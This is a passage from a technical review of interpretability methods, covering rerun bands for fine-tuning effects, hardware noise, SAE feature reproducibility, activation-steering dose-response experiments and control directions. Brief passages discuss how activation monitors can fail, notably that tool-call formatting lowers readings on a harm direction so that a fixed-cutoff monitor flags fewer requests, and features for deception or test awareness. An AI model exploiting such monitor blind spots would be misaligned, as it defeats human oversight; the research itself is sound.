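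Reaching p = 0.05 takes 19 reruns, and the base has to differ from the rest more than any other of the 20 models does. Chen and colleagues later did 20 reruns, which were 0.030 to 0.039 from one another and 0.057 to 0.064 from the base, giving p ≤ 1/21, or 0.048. The extra runs also made the band about two and a half times as wide as with four, because a small number of reruns tends to miss the extremes. In the Greek study, one run in three did much worse than the others. If that were the true rate, a set of four reruns would include no such run about 20% of the time.

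With four reruns, even an enormous shift can't get below p = 0.2 if the test assumes only exchangeability. A researcher can get a smaller value by assuming that the distances follow a particular distribution, such as a normal one, but four runs are too few to check that assumption. Other evidence still counts, and the supervised result was already fairly convincing with four reruns because the shift was far outside the band and also appeared in Llama.

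Planning a study raises a separate question, which is how many runs it takes to detect a difference of a given size. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a standard formula that assumes normally distributed results:

runs per recipe = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between reruns and Δ is the difference to be detected. The constants correspond to a 5% false-positive rate and a 90% chance of detection. Their σ was 4.4 points, so the largest effect they had measured, 6.3 points, would have needed about 11 runs per recipe. An effect of 3.2 points would have needed about 40. They couldn't afford either.

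### Why the base is not just another run

The base can't literally be exchangeable with the fine-tuned models, since all of them started from it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and call the assumption a modelling choice. A simple case shows why it matters. Suppose that every run moves an activation by a distance m in a direction common to all runs, and by a distance r in a direction of its own. If all these directions are at right angles, which is roughly true of random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, then:

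distance from the base to a run = √(m² + r²)

distance between two runs = √(r² + r²) = 1.41r

If training has no common effect, m is 0, and the base is at distance r from each run, while the runs are 1.41r from each other. The base falls outside the band only if m is larger than r, so the test is stricter here than it looks, and a base outside the band is good evidence of a common effect. The paper doesn't claim that this holds for its graphs, where distances behave differently.

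By the same calculation, staying inside the band is not evidence that nothing changed. If m is 0.8r, every run has moved in the same direction by nearly as much as its own random part, but the base is still only 1.28r from each run, which is inside the band.

The reinforcement learning results may contain such an effect. Each run differed from the base by 172 to 197 edges and from the other runs by 180 to 201. If the runs had changed unrelated edges, they would have differed from each other by about twice as many edges as from the base. Two typical runs must therefore have shared about half of their changes. Reinforcement learning may have had a consistent effect on the shared edges, or those edges may have been so close to the cutoff of 10,000 that almost any disturbance would have removed them. We can't tell which from these counts.

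As with rewordings, averaging the shifts would be a more sensitive test, because the individual parts mostly cancel. With 16 runs, their average shrinks to a quarter of r, while the common part stays at m. To claim that a recipe has no meaningful effect, researchers would also have to decide in advance how small a shift counts as negligible and show that the true shift is smaller. Chen and colleagues did not do this for reinforcement learning, and they describe their result only as a failure to detect a shift.

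### Noise from the hardware

A model's measured activations can change even if nobody retrains it. After submitting their paper, Chen and colleagues rebuilt the base model's graph with the same weights, code and texts but on a different type of GPU, and got a different graph. The two graphs were 0.037 apart, about as far apart as graphs from two separate training runs. In checks with four models, rebuilding a graph on the original type of GPU reproduced it exactly, while switching to another type changed it by 0.03 to 0.037.

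The likely cause is that different GPUs round numbers differently in low-precision arithmetic. The graph keeps exactly 10,000 edges, so a tiny change can swap the edge ranked 9,995th with the one ranked 10,005th. Features close to the cutoff of a TopK SAE drop out for the same reason when the input text is reworded.

Noise from differences between GPU types had produced a convincing but false pattern. In the original analysis, no preference-trained models fell outside the band after 12 steps, two did after 29 and four did after 60, so the effect seemed to grow with training. But the base graph came from one type of GPU and the others from different types. When the researchers rebuilt all the graphs on the same type, the counts became three, one and three, and they withdrew the claim. The shift after supervised training fell only slightly, from 0.059–0.063 to 0.057–0.062.

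Fixing the seed doesn't make training repeatable. Two preference-training runs with the same seed, machine and batches of data matched for five steps and then diverged. Their training code differed slightly, but a run with unchanged code also diverged from an earlier run on another machine with the same type of GPU. A rerun band therefore includes variation from sources other than the seed.

### Whether the shift changed how the model works

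Chen and colleagues looked at the edges that were present in the base model and all the reinforcement learning runs but missing after supervised fine-tuning. Of these edges' total weight, 63% was on edges leading to a single feature at layer 22, which responds to numbers, whitespace and markup. This might suggest that supervised fine-tuning had cut the connections to that feature.

Removing the contributions of the relevant layer-14 features raised the layer-22 feature's activity by 4.9% in the base model and 5.7% in the fine-tuned one. The influence was therefore no weaker after fine-tuning, even though the edges had disappeared from the graph. Two features can be active together less often without any change in how one affects the other.

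A larger, preregistered experiment tested whether fine-tuning had changed what the features do. The researchers took the layer-14 features whose edges appeared only in the fine-tuned model's graph, replaced their contributions with values from another prompt, and measured the change in next-token probabilities on 4,816 new prompts. With graphs of 10,000 edges, the average effect was 12 times, and the median effect 3.5 times, that of random features that were active equally often.

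If fine-tuning had built a new mechanism from these features, however, they should matter more in the fine-tuned model than in the base. To allow for features that matter everywhere, the test compared them with features whose edges appeared only in the base graph:

interaction = (fine-tuned-only effect − base-only effect, in the fine-tuned model) − (the same difference, in the base model)

A new mechanism should make this value positive, but it was −0.016 nats of KL divergence with 10,000 edges and −0.027 with 5,000. Both values were statistically distinguishable from zero but small compared with the features' total effects of 0.37 and 0.55. With 2,000 edges, the base-only features had less effect than random ones, so the comparison was uninformative. Supervised fine-tuning had changed the graph in a repeatable way, but the experiment did not support the claim that it had changed the mechanism.

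### How often studies repeat the training

Most studies of this kind don't include a rerun band. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues review recent work on how reinforcement learning changes a model's internals, and they know of none that compares the claimed change with the variation between training runs. For example, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained one base model on the same data with supervised learning and with reinforcement learning. They found that reinforcement learning changed fewer features, but they ran each method only once. Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared six preference-training methods in three model families without checking whether the methods differed by more than reruns of the same method would. The appendix also mentions a GPT-2 audit in which 146 SAE features passed a corrected significance threshold, but the strongest ranked first in only one of five seeded runs.

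Some studies don't even compare the trained model with its base. In the Qwen model after reinforcement learning, the top 1% of active features received 42.9% of the weight in the co-activation graph, compared with 42.7% in the base model. Without the base figure, a reader could mistake the 42.9% for an effect of the training.

Some papers do repeat training. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measures how fine-tuning shifts a model's internal associations with social groups. It repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds on each of two datasets, and the shift had a standard deviation of only 0.003 between runs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), which measures behaviour, repeated one of its settings five times with different samples of the training documents. The results varied little compared with the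 differences of 0.3 to 0.6 between settings. Part of that variation was sampling error, because each run's score came from only 200 to 245 answers, which gives a standard error of about 0.03 if the rate is near one half.

For large public models, outsiders often have no reruns to compare. Tülu 3, a family of models trained from Llama-3.1-8B, includes one released model for each training stage except the last, which has two versions trained with different reinforcement learning methods. These versions were 0.042 and 0.094 from their shared starting model and 0.097 from each other, so neither training step was larger than the difference between the two results. But a single pair of runs can't give a p-value below 1/3, and this pair also differed in method. Repeating the training on a smaller model would take less compute, but it would measure the noise of a different recipe.

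### What else can change with the seed

A study that reports results for several seeds may have repeated something other than the training. Each kind of repetition tests a different claim.

| What changes | What stays the same | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The training run | Recipe, SAE and test prompts | Whether the recipe causes the shift |
| The SAE | The model and its activations | Whether a feature appears in more than one dictionary |
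| The random controls | The model and the intervention | Whether the control result is typical |
| The generated text | The model and the prompts | Whether the result depends on one set of answers |

SAE seeds matter most for claims about a named feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations with different starting weights. Each SAE feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. They paired the features of two SAEs as closely as possible, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both of its vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the partner's. By this rule, SAEs with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%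 of them, and SAEs with about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42%.

Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia's activations, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had clear, accurate descriptions, so a convincing description is not evidence that another SAE would contain the feature.

The overlap depends heavily on how researchers train the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and more after longer training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a match of 93.3% for a dictionary with only 15 features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) showed with SAEs for Gemma-2-2B that the amount of data also matters. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of its features with one trained on 500 million, and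 an SAE trained on 50 million shared 29%, although both reconstructed activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million. A good reconstruction score is therefore little evidence that the features are reproducible, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting both reconstruction and reproducibility.

Features can look stable across seeds because the runs share a starting point. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) retrained its SAEs with a second seed and found that over 99.5% of features had their closest match at the same position in the dictionary. Two dictionaries with independent random starts would be unlikely to have their features in the same order, so both runs presumably began from the same dictionary. The check shows that the later training was stable, but not that training from a fresh start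 would produce the same features.

Unstable features seem to matter less individually. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature in one SAE recurred in the others, comparing only decoder vectors. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most recurred in nearly all of them or almost none. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also occupied similar regions of activation space in different SAEs, which suggests that each SAE divided the same region in its own way. A claim about such a region is therefore safer than a claim about one feature within it. Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, so a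 rarely active feature for deception or test awareness especially needs checking in a second SAE.

Chen and colleagues used one SAE for every model, which keeps this variation out of the distances between models. It doesn't remove the uncertainty about any feature they name, such as the one for numbers and markup.

Choosing an SAE by its benchmark scores introduces more noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same SAE five times with different evaluation seeds. The standard deviation ranged from about 0.2% of the average score on the steadiest benchmarks to 39% on the noisiest. When two SAEs are scored once each, a difference between them is reliable only if it exceeds about 3.93 standard deviations. That threshold was less than 0.01 on the steadiest benchmarks, but 0.083 on one of the noisier ones, where the average score was only 0.094.

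Chanin then trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. On several benchmarks, a different variant scored best with each seed. Only seven of 34 measures showed a clear difference between the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

Random controls can mislead in the same way if a study draws only one. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removed attention heads that help models continue repeated sequences, and for comparison removed randomly chosen heads from the same layers. In Pythia 1B, the first random choice raised accuracy from 4% to 36%. Eight more choices gave accuracies from 0.7% to 28%, with an average of 8%. In OLMo 1B, accuracy stayed between 0.75% and 1.95% for all nine choices, close to the original 1%. One control would have been enough for OLMo but badly misleading for Pythia, which Xu could learn only by drawing more. The heads also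 depend on the training seed. When Xu trained a small model six times, every run learned to recall a code word from earlier in the text, but each used different heads.

When a study measures activations on text the models wrote, random variation in that text also affects the result. Chen and colleagues had two models, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, continue a set of prompts. They then measured how evenly a separate model's SAE features were spread over the generated text. The first measurement showed almost no difference between the two (−0.005 standard deviations). Three more measurements, with different numbers of prompts and continuations, gave +0.26, +0.32 and −0.19. The sign of the difference changed even though the models stayed the same.

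## Experiments that push activations and watch the output

Rewordings, inserted text and repeated training runs show how far activations move under ordinary conditions, but not how far an activation has to move before the model's output changes. To measure that, researchers push an activation by growing amounts along a chosen direction, run the remaining layers, and record the change in the output at each step. This is a dose-response experiment in which the dose is the size of the push.

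There are two common ways to push. A straight push is steering with a growing strength. A rotation turns the activation **h** towards a direction **d** by an angle θ:

cos(θ) **h** + sin(θ) ‖**h**‖ **d**⊥

Here **d**⊥ is the part of **d** at right angles to **h**, rescaled to length one. A straight push usually changes the activation's length as well as its direction, while a rotation keeps the length fixed. Rotating by θ moves the activation by 2 sin(θ/2) times its length, so a 40° rotation moves it by 68% of its length.

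Researchers usually measure the effect as the next-token KL divergence or the distance between the pushed and original activations at a late layer. They often reduce the curve of effect against push size to a threshold dose, the smallest push that produces an effect of a chosen size. If reaching a KL of 0.5 requires a push of 10 along one direction and 40 along another, the model is four times as sensitive to the first direction at that level. The ratio may differ at another level because the two curves can have different shapes.

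### Flat regions with sharp edges

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran this experiment on GPT-2 small with ten-token passages of web text. They rotated the last token's activation near the start of the model in random directions. The KL barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, then rose. They called this flat region around a real activation a plateau. When they started from artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, the KL rose immediately.

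Heimersheim and Mendel had expected a plateau because of superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap, so each active feature adds a little noise to the others, and the model needs some way to suppress small disturbances. A random push changes thousands of features slightly, so it resembles this noise. But they also warned that the explanation might be trivial, since GPT-2 may behave oddly on activations that no text produces.

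Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved activations in a straight line from one prompt's value to another's, in 50 steps. They used Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The output stayed almost constant, jumped, and stayed almost constant again between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "very" replaced by "in". It changed at a nearly even rate between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". They concluded that the first two activations lie in different stable regions and the other two probably share one.

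With 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, the jump became steeper in larger models and with more training. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

These regions make it hard to judge a shift by its length. A push that has no visible effect when it starts near the middle of a region can change the output completely when it starts near the edge, even if its length and direction are the same.

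Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues found a similar structure in three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B (*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, 2026). They traced circles through pairs of activations and measured how quickly the output of a block of layers changed along the way. Between two real activations they found a barrier, where the output changed quickly, with a region of slower change on each side. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones usually had no barrier between them. When a real pair and an artificial pair were compared at random, the real pair had the higher barrier 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the model.

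This complicates the GPT-2 result. Artificial activations in these models also sat in a quiet region, which over a single layer looked much like the region around a real activation. Unlike the artificial ones, each real activation had its own region, but this became visible only over several layers.

Finlayson and colleagues also tested whether the regions help in choosing a steering strength. They steered Llama from English towards Chinese, using either one fixed strength or a strength adjusted to place each activation in the next quiet region. On 10,000 tokens of web text, the model's top prediction was a Chinese token 74.8% of the time with the best fixed strength they had found on other text, and 77.9% with the adjusted strength. Choosing the ideal strength for every token gave 82.4%. The distance to the edge of a region varies between tokens, but in this case a single well-chosen strength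 produced most of the effect.

### A baseline that removed the starting activation

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that pushing a GPT-2 activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than pushing it towards an artificial one. They treated the difference between two real activations as a rough stand-in for a feature direction, so the result suggested that models are especially sensitive to their own features.

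Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. A push from **h** towards a target **t** follows the direction **t** − **h**, which contains the starting activation with a minus sign. After a fraction λ of the way, the activation is

**h** + λ(**t** − **h**) = (1 − λ)**h** + λ**t**

Halfway along, the push has removed half of the original activation, so it erases what the model had computed about the text as well as adding something new. Erasing seems to matter more, since Jack Lindsey reported earlier that removing an active SAE feature changes the output much more than doubling it does.

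Their replacement is the covariance-matched mixture. Draw two artificial activations **r**₁ and **r**₂ from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, and use the difference between them:

**d** = (**r**₁ − **r**₂) / ‖**r**₁ − **r**₂‖

This direction doesn't include the starting activation, and the mean cancels out. The covariance remains, so the direction mostly lies along the directions in which activations ordinarily vary. An isotropic random direction doesn't, because it is equally likely to have any orientation. If ten directions contain 90% of the variance in a 768-dimensional model, a mixture direction will typically have roughly 90% of its squared length along them, but an isotropic one will have only about 10/768, or 1.3%.

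Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 small by up to 101 units, using about 2 million tokens. Two real activations at that layer are 81.59 units apart on average. Directions that subtracted the starting activation from a target, real or artificial, changed the output more than mixtures did, and mixtures changed it more than isotropic directions did. Among directions that did not subtract the starting activation, differences between real activations changed the output barely more than differences between artificial ones. Heimersheim then added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in the finding.

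The correction leaves part of the original result unexplained. Both arms of the 2024 comparison subtracted the starting activation, so the flaw doesn't by itself explain why one arm had more effect than the other. Heimersheim and Mendel had also seen the gap with rotations, where the flaw can't apply. Rotating **h** towards **t** follows the same path as rotating it along **t** − **h**, because only the part at right angles to **h** counts. Lee and Heimersheim tested only straight pushes, at a later layer, and averaged over all tokens. The size of the problem also depends on the measurement. In Daniel Lee's longer online account (2024), subtracting the starting activation at layer 2 made little difference when the effect was measured as a distance at layer 11.

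### The anomaly in SAE reconstruction errors

The new baseline also changed the interpretation of a puzzling result about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing GPT-2's activations with an SAE's imperfect reconstructions changed the model's predictions far more than moving the activations the same distance in an isotropic random direction. Gurnee called these reconstruction errors pathological because they seemed to damage exactly the information the model used to make its predictions.

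Lee and Heimersheim repeated the test and got the same gap. They then moved the activations by the same distance along mixture directions, and the average KL was generally close to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6 the two were nearly equal for SAEs of different sparsity. At other layers the reconstructions' KL was somewhat higher or lower, for unclear reasons. Most of the apparent anomaly came from comparing the reconstructions with directions the model barely responds to.

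Pushing along SAE feature directions also had more effect than an isotropic push, for every type of feature tested. Compared with the mixture baseline, some SAEs' features had more effect and others less, depending on the type of SAE and how many features it activates at once. The isotropic comparison alone might suggest that SAEs find the model's real variables, so a report that a direction has "more effect than random" means little without a description of how the random directions were generated.

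### Contrastive directions and their mixtures

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) revisited whether models favour feature directions. If a model suppresses noise while keeping its features, it should respond more to a push along one feature than to an equally strong push split between two. They call this feature-specific error correction.

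Their main candidates were contrastive directions, computed as the difference in means over at least 30 matched pairs of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Of the 33 they made, 14 were for concepts such as gender and wealth, ten for natural languages and nine for programming languages. They rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 and measured how far it had moved by the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short passages. The main model was Gemma-2-9B, from the family that had been an exception in 2024.

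The first threshold was the same for all directions and was based on the response to random ones. But sensitivity, measured by KL, varied across directions by a factor of up to about 70, so the least responsive directions never reached the threshold and the most responsive crossed it after a tiny rotation. It was replaced by a separate threshold for each pair of directions, set at half of the smaller of the two directions' maximum effects.

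This solves the practical problem but makes angles hard to compare between pairs. If the maximum effects are 20 and 30 for one pair and 200 and 300 for another, the thresholds are 10 and 100, so a threshold angle of 15° corresponds to a change ten times larger in the second pair. Within a pair, the angles still show whether a mixture needs a larger push than either direction alone.

To measure this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted an exponent p. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the threshold angles for the two directions, and θ the threshold angle for a mixture that makes an angle φ with the first. Then:

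(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1

If p is 2, as in the Fisher approximation for small steps, mixing directions does not weaken their effect. If p is larger, mixtures have less effect than the original directions. An even mixture of two equally sensitive directions then has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far, measured in sin θ, to have the same effect as either one alone. The last column of the table gives this factor for the mean exponents.

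| Directions | How researchers obtain them | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Matched prompts that differ in one concept | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| SAE features | The 33 most active features of one SAE | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| MELBO | A search for pushes with the largest effect on a later layer | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Random differences | Averages of 30 differences between unrelated activations | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
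| Isotropic random | Every orientation equally likely | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |
| Principal components | Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |

The random differences are the most demanding control. They share the covariance of real activations and are averaged like the contrastive directions, but no concept connects the pairs, so the gap between 2.42 and 2.05 is hard to attribute to the shape of the data. The contrastive result also held in five other models, at three later layers, and when the threshold was halved or doubled, with mean exponents between 2.24 and 2.63. The SAE result comes only from Gemma-2-9B.

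Still, an extra push of 6% is a small advantage. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true advantage is larger, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features. In an artificial network with known features, they found an exponent of 3 to 3.4 for the true feature directions, which corresponds to an extra push of 12% to 15%. The exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones. They don't put much weight on these values, because the artificial network has only two layers and differs from a language model in other ways.

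A high exponent also doesn't show that a direction is a feature. In preliminary work, the researchers searched for directions that maximised the exponent and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. The exponent doesn't measure sensitivity either, because each direction is scaled by its own threshold. A direction with hardly any effect could have a high exponent, and a very influential one could have an exponent of 2. Plateaus might also come from something other than error correction, such as general robustness learned in training.

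### Doses that the model never meets

A dose-response curve can extend far beyond any value that occurs on real text. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined this with an SAE feature that earlier researchers had linked to unfamiliar names. They added the feature's direction to the activations of Gemma 2 2B-IT, with a strength of about twice the activation's length. On 400 questions about entities the model didn't know, this raised the share it declined to answer from 33% to 79%.

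They then set the feature to fixed values at the name's last token only. A value near the 95th percentile of its natural range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. The value that steering had reached, which was higher than any that occurred naturally, raised it by 12.0 points. In the same kind of test, setting a direction for refusing instructions to its average value on refused prompts raised refusals by 29 points, so the method can detect an effect at natural values when there is one.

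The effect of a push can also depend on which way it goes. Che and Li built a difference-in-means direction between known and unknown entities in Llama 3.1 8B. The model declined questions about unknown entities 44.75 points more often than questions about known ones. Copying the unknown entity's value along this direction into a matched question about a known entity reproduced 89% of the gap (about 40 points). Copying the known entity's value into the question about the unknown entity removed only 7% of it (about 3 points). In Gemma, the first change reproduced 27% of the gap and the second removed 61%.

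The Llama value was therefore nearly sufficient to produce the behaviour, but the behaviour hardly depended on it at that layer and token. Other components may carry the same information, or later layers may compensate for the change. Either way, we can't use a curve recorded while pushing in one direction to predict the effect of pushing in the opposite direction.

### Large natural shifts with little effect

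An activation can also move a long way by itself without much effect on the answer. Huang and Liu changed the number Qwen3-4B chose from 17 to 15 by adding 1.82 to one neuron's activation. When the model had given a different number earlier in the conversation, the same neuron moved by 4.9 units, 2.7 times as far as the edit moved it. In Qwen3-8B, where they studied a different neuron, the figure was 7.2. Yet the neuron's own effect was only about 1% of the difference that the earlier number made to the output.

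They confirmed this by copying the neuron's value from one conversation into another. On a scale where 1 means the output fully matches the other conversation, the result was 0.0007 in the smaller model and 0.0014 in the larger. This scale understates the effect, because moving the log-odds halfway to their target can score as low as 0.065. But in a narrower test with the first digit fixed, replacing the attention states stored for the earlier number scored 0.753 and 0.903. Most of the information about the earlier number evidently reached the answer without passing through this neuron.

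The edit of 1.82 succeeded partly because Huang and Liu had chosen a prompt on which the model was almost undecided. After the first digit, 1, the odds of 7 over 5 were about 1.5 to 1, and the edit brought them just below even. On another prompt, a slightly larger edit lowered the odds from about 56,000 to 1 to about 39,000 to 1, and the answer stayed at 17. The log-odds changed by similar amounts, 0.42 and 0.36.

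The measurements of 1.82 and 4.9 come from different prompts and different points in the conversation, so their ratio is only a rough comparison. But it is enough to show that a dose that changes one answer can't serve as a general threshold for a large shift, even for a single neuron.

### What an output scale measures and what it misses

An output scale works across layers and models. To apply it to a natural shift, researchers can project the shift onto the direction of interest and compare the result with the threshold dose on the same prompts. Suppose a prompt moves the activation by 6 units along a direction, and reaching the threshold KL of 0.5 takes 12 units along that direction but 36 along a typical covariance-matched mixture. The model is three times as sensitive to the direction as to the typical mixture, but the natural shift is half of the threshold dose. The shift may produce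 far less than half of the threshold KL, because the curve can be flat at first, so the sweep should include a dose of exactly 6 to measure the effect directly.

The threshold also has to suit the behaviour. Heimersheim and Mendel used a KL of 0.5 to compare directions in GPT-2, but the edit that changed 17 to 15 had a KL of only 0.022 over the possible answers. For the first digit alone, the KL was about 0.00000004, so a researcher who measured only that token would have concluded that the edit did nothing.

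A single number for the whole distribution, such as the KL divergence, can hide how individual tokens respond. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) shows mathematically that as steering strength increases, tokens unrelated to the target concept can start losing probability while the target's tokens are still gaining it. For a study of refusals, plotting the probability of refusing makes more sense than plotting the KL divergence alone. Linking a change in that probability to the concept of refusal requires further controls.

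The most serious limitation is that these experiments can miss information that the model has but doesn't use. On an output scale for wagers, any shift along Walsh and Barkett's direction for settled outcomes would count as zero. A model's activations might also encode that a prompt is a test without changing its answer. That information could still affect its answer to the next question, or on a task that the researchers didn't try.

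A monitoring tool can also read information that does not affect the current output. A shift is useful to such a tool if it is reliably larger than the shifts on ordinary prompts, even if pushing the activation by the same amount would not change the answer.

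## Random directions and shuffled labels as controls for a named concept

A prompt that changes an activation a lot will usually move it along a "harm direction", so a study that reports such a shift needs to test whether it is specific to harm. Researchers can do this by repeating the measurement along control directions. If many of those show a shift just as large, the measurement gives no reason to single out harm.

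### Four kinds of control direction

The controls differ in how much they share with the concept direction. In the table, **Σ** is the covariance matrix of the activations, **U** contains the few directions in which activations vary most, and **d**ᵢ is the difference between the two activations in the i-th pair of examples. Researchers then rescale each direction, usually to length one.

| Control | Formula | What it shares with the concept direction |
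|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | **z**, with every orientation equally likely | Only its length |
| Covariance-matched | **r**, drawn from a normal distribution with covariance **Σ** | The way activations ordinarily vary |
| Main subspace | **Ua**, with random weights **a** | A place among the directions of largest variation |
| Shuffled-label | (1/n) Σ εᵢ**d**ᵢ, with each εᵢ set to +1 or −1 by a coin flip | The examples and the method, but not the labels |

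Random directions are the most common control and usually the weakest. In a space with D dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√D. Qwen3-14B's hidden states have 5,120 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.014. A cosine of 0.1 would be seven standard deviations from zero, which a random direction would almost never reach.

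This makes random directions easy to beat. If a shift in that model is 10 units long, its projection onto a random direction is typically about 0.14 units. A direction for anything else that differs between the two prompts, such as language or layout, needs a cosine of only 0.1 with the shift to give a projection of 1 unit, about seven times as much. So a projection of 1 unit onto a harm direction is larger than the random ones, but a layout direction could give the same result.

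### A harm direction that random directions often matched

Random directions are a much harder test if the researcher divides each projection by the ordinary spread along that direction. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, while studying why models refuse fewer harmful requests when they can use software tools. They gave eight models each request twice, once as ordinary conversation and once with tools to call. They built a difference-in-means direction for harm from harmful and benign requests, pooling both versions.

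In the seven dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the tool version scored lower on the harm direction for 81% to 100% of requests. This could mean that tools lead the models to represent a request as less harmful.

To test this, they compared the harm direction with 400 random directions in each model. For a direction **u** of length one, the effect size was

d(**u**) = |**Δ**·**u**| / s(**u**)

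where **Δ** is the average difference between the conversational and tool activations just before the answer begins, and s(**u**) is the standard deviation along **u** within each form. This is the standardised projection without its sign.

| Model | Harm direction | Median random direction | 95th percentile of random directions | Percentile of the harm direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 1.57 | 4.50 | 26th |
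| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 1.11 | 3.73 | 34th |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.72 | 1.04 | 3.05 | 35th |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.86 | 1.26 | 3.54 | 36th |
| Ministral-3-8B | 1.36 | 1.35 | 3.57 | 51st |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.28 | 1.15 | 3.31 | 56th |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.18 | 0.94 | 2.40 | 59th |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.28 | 1.07 | 2.59 | 60th |

In four of the eight models, the activations moved less along the harm direction than along the median random direction. The strongest result, in Gemma-4-31B, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.40. Rodríguez and colleagues concluded that tools shift the activations systematically, but not towards or away from harm in particular.

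Random directions give such large values of d because the number of dimensions cancels out. With more dimensions, the projection of **Δ** onto a random direction and the spread along that direction shrink by the same factor. If no single direction dominates the variance, d(**u**) for a random direction is roughly |z| times the ratio of the length of **Δ** to the typical distance between a request's activation and the average for its form, where z is a standard normal variable. The 95th percentile should then be 2.9 times the median, and in the table it is 2.4 to 3.4 times. For Qwen3-8B, the median of 1.11 implies that **Δ** was about 1.6 times as long as that typical distance. The tool format moved the activations so far overall that a shift of one standard deviation along a random direction was not unusual.

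Dividing by the spread can also make a change along a concept direction look too small. The harm direction separates harmful requests from benign ones, so s(**u**) will be large along that direction if it pools the two kinds. Computing the spread separately for harmful and benign requests would avoid this. Whatever caused the lower readings, they would make a monitor with a fixed cut-off on the harm direction flag fewer requests made through tools.

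### Three controls at equal strength

To compare steering directions at equal strength, Luo and colleagues adjusted each one so that the KL divergence on unrelated prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11. They tested a difference-in-means direction meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They added it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and measured how much more the model favoured the non-sycophantic of two answers, averaged over 128 questions.

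The score rose by 4.23. They then ran 960 control directions, 320 of each of three kinds, on the same questions.

| Control | 95th percentile of the effect | Controls that reached 4.23 | Corrected p-value | Standard deviation of cosines with the original | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Main subspace (eight directions) | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
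| Shuffled-label | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

At the threshold of 0.01 that they had fixed in advance, the direction passed the first two comparisons and narrowly failed the third. It would have passed the third if two shuffled directions had scored above 4.23 instead of four, which would have given p = 3/321, or 0.009. At the usual 5% level, it would have passed all three.

The number of controls matters here too. An initial run used 100 directions of each kind, so no p-value could be lower than 1/101. The Holm correction for multiple comparisons multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by 3, which makes it at least 3 × 1/101, or about 0.03. That was too high for the run to pass against all three kinds.

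If the sycophancy direction lay entirely within the span of the eight main directions, its cosines with random mixtures of them would have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.354. The measured standard deviation was 0.338, so about nine-tenths of the sycophancy direction's squared length lay within that span. The expected share for a uniformly random direction is 0.16%.

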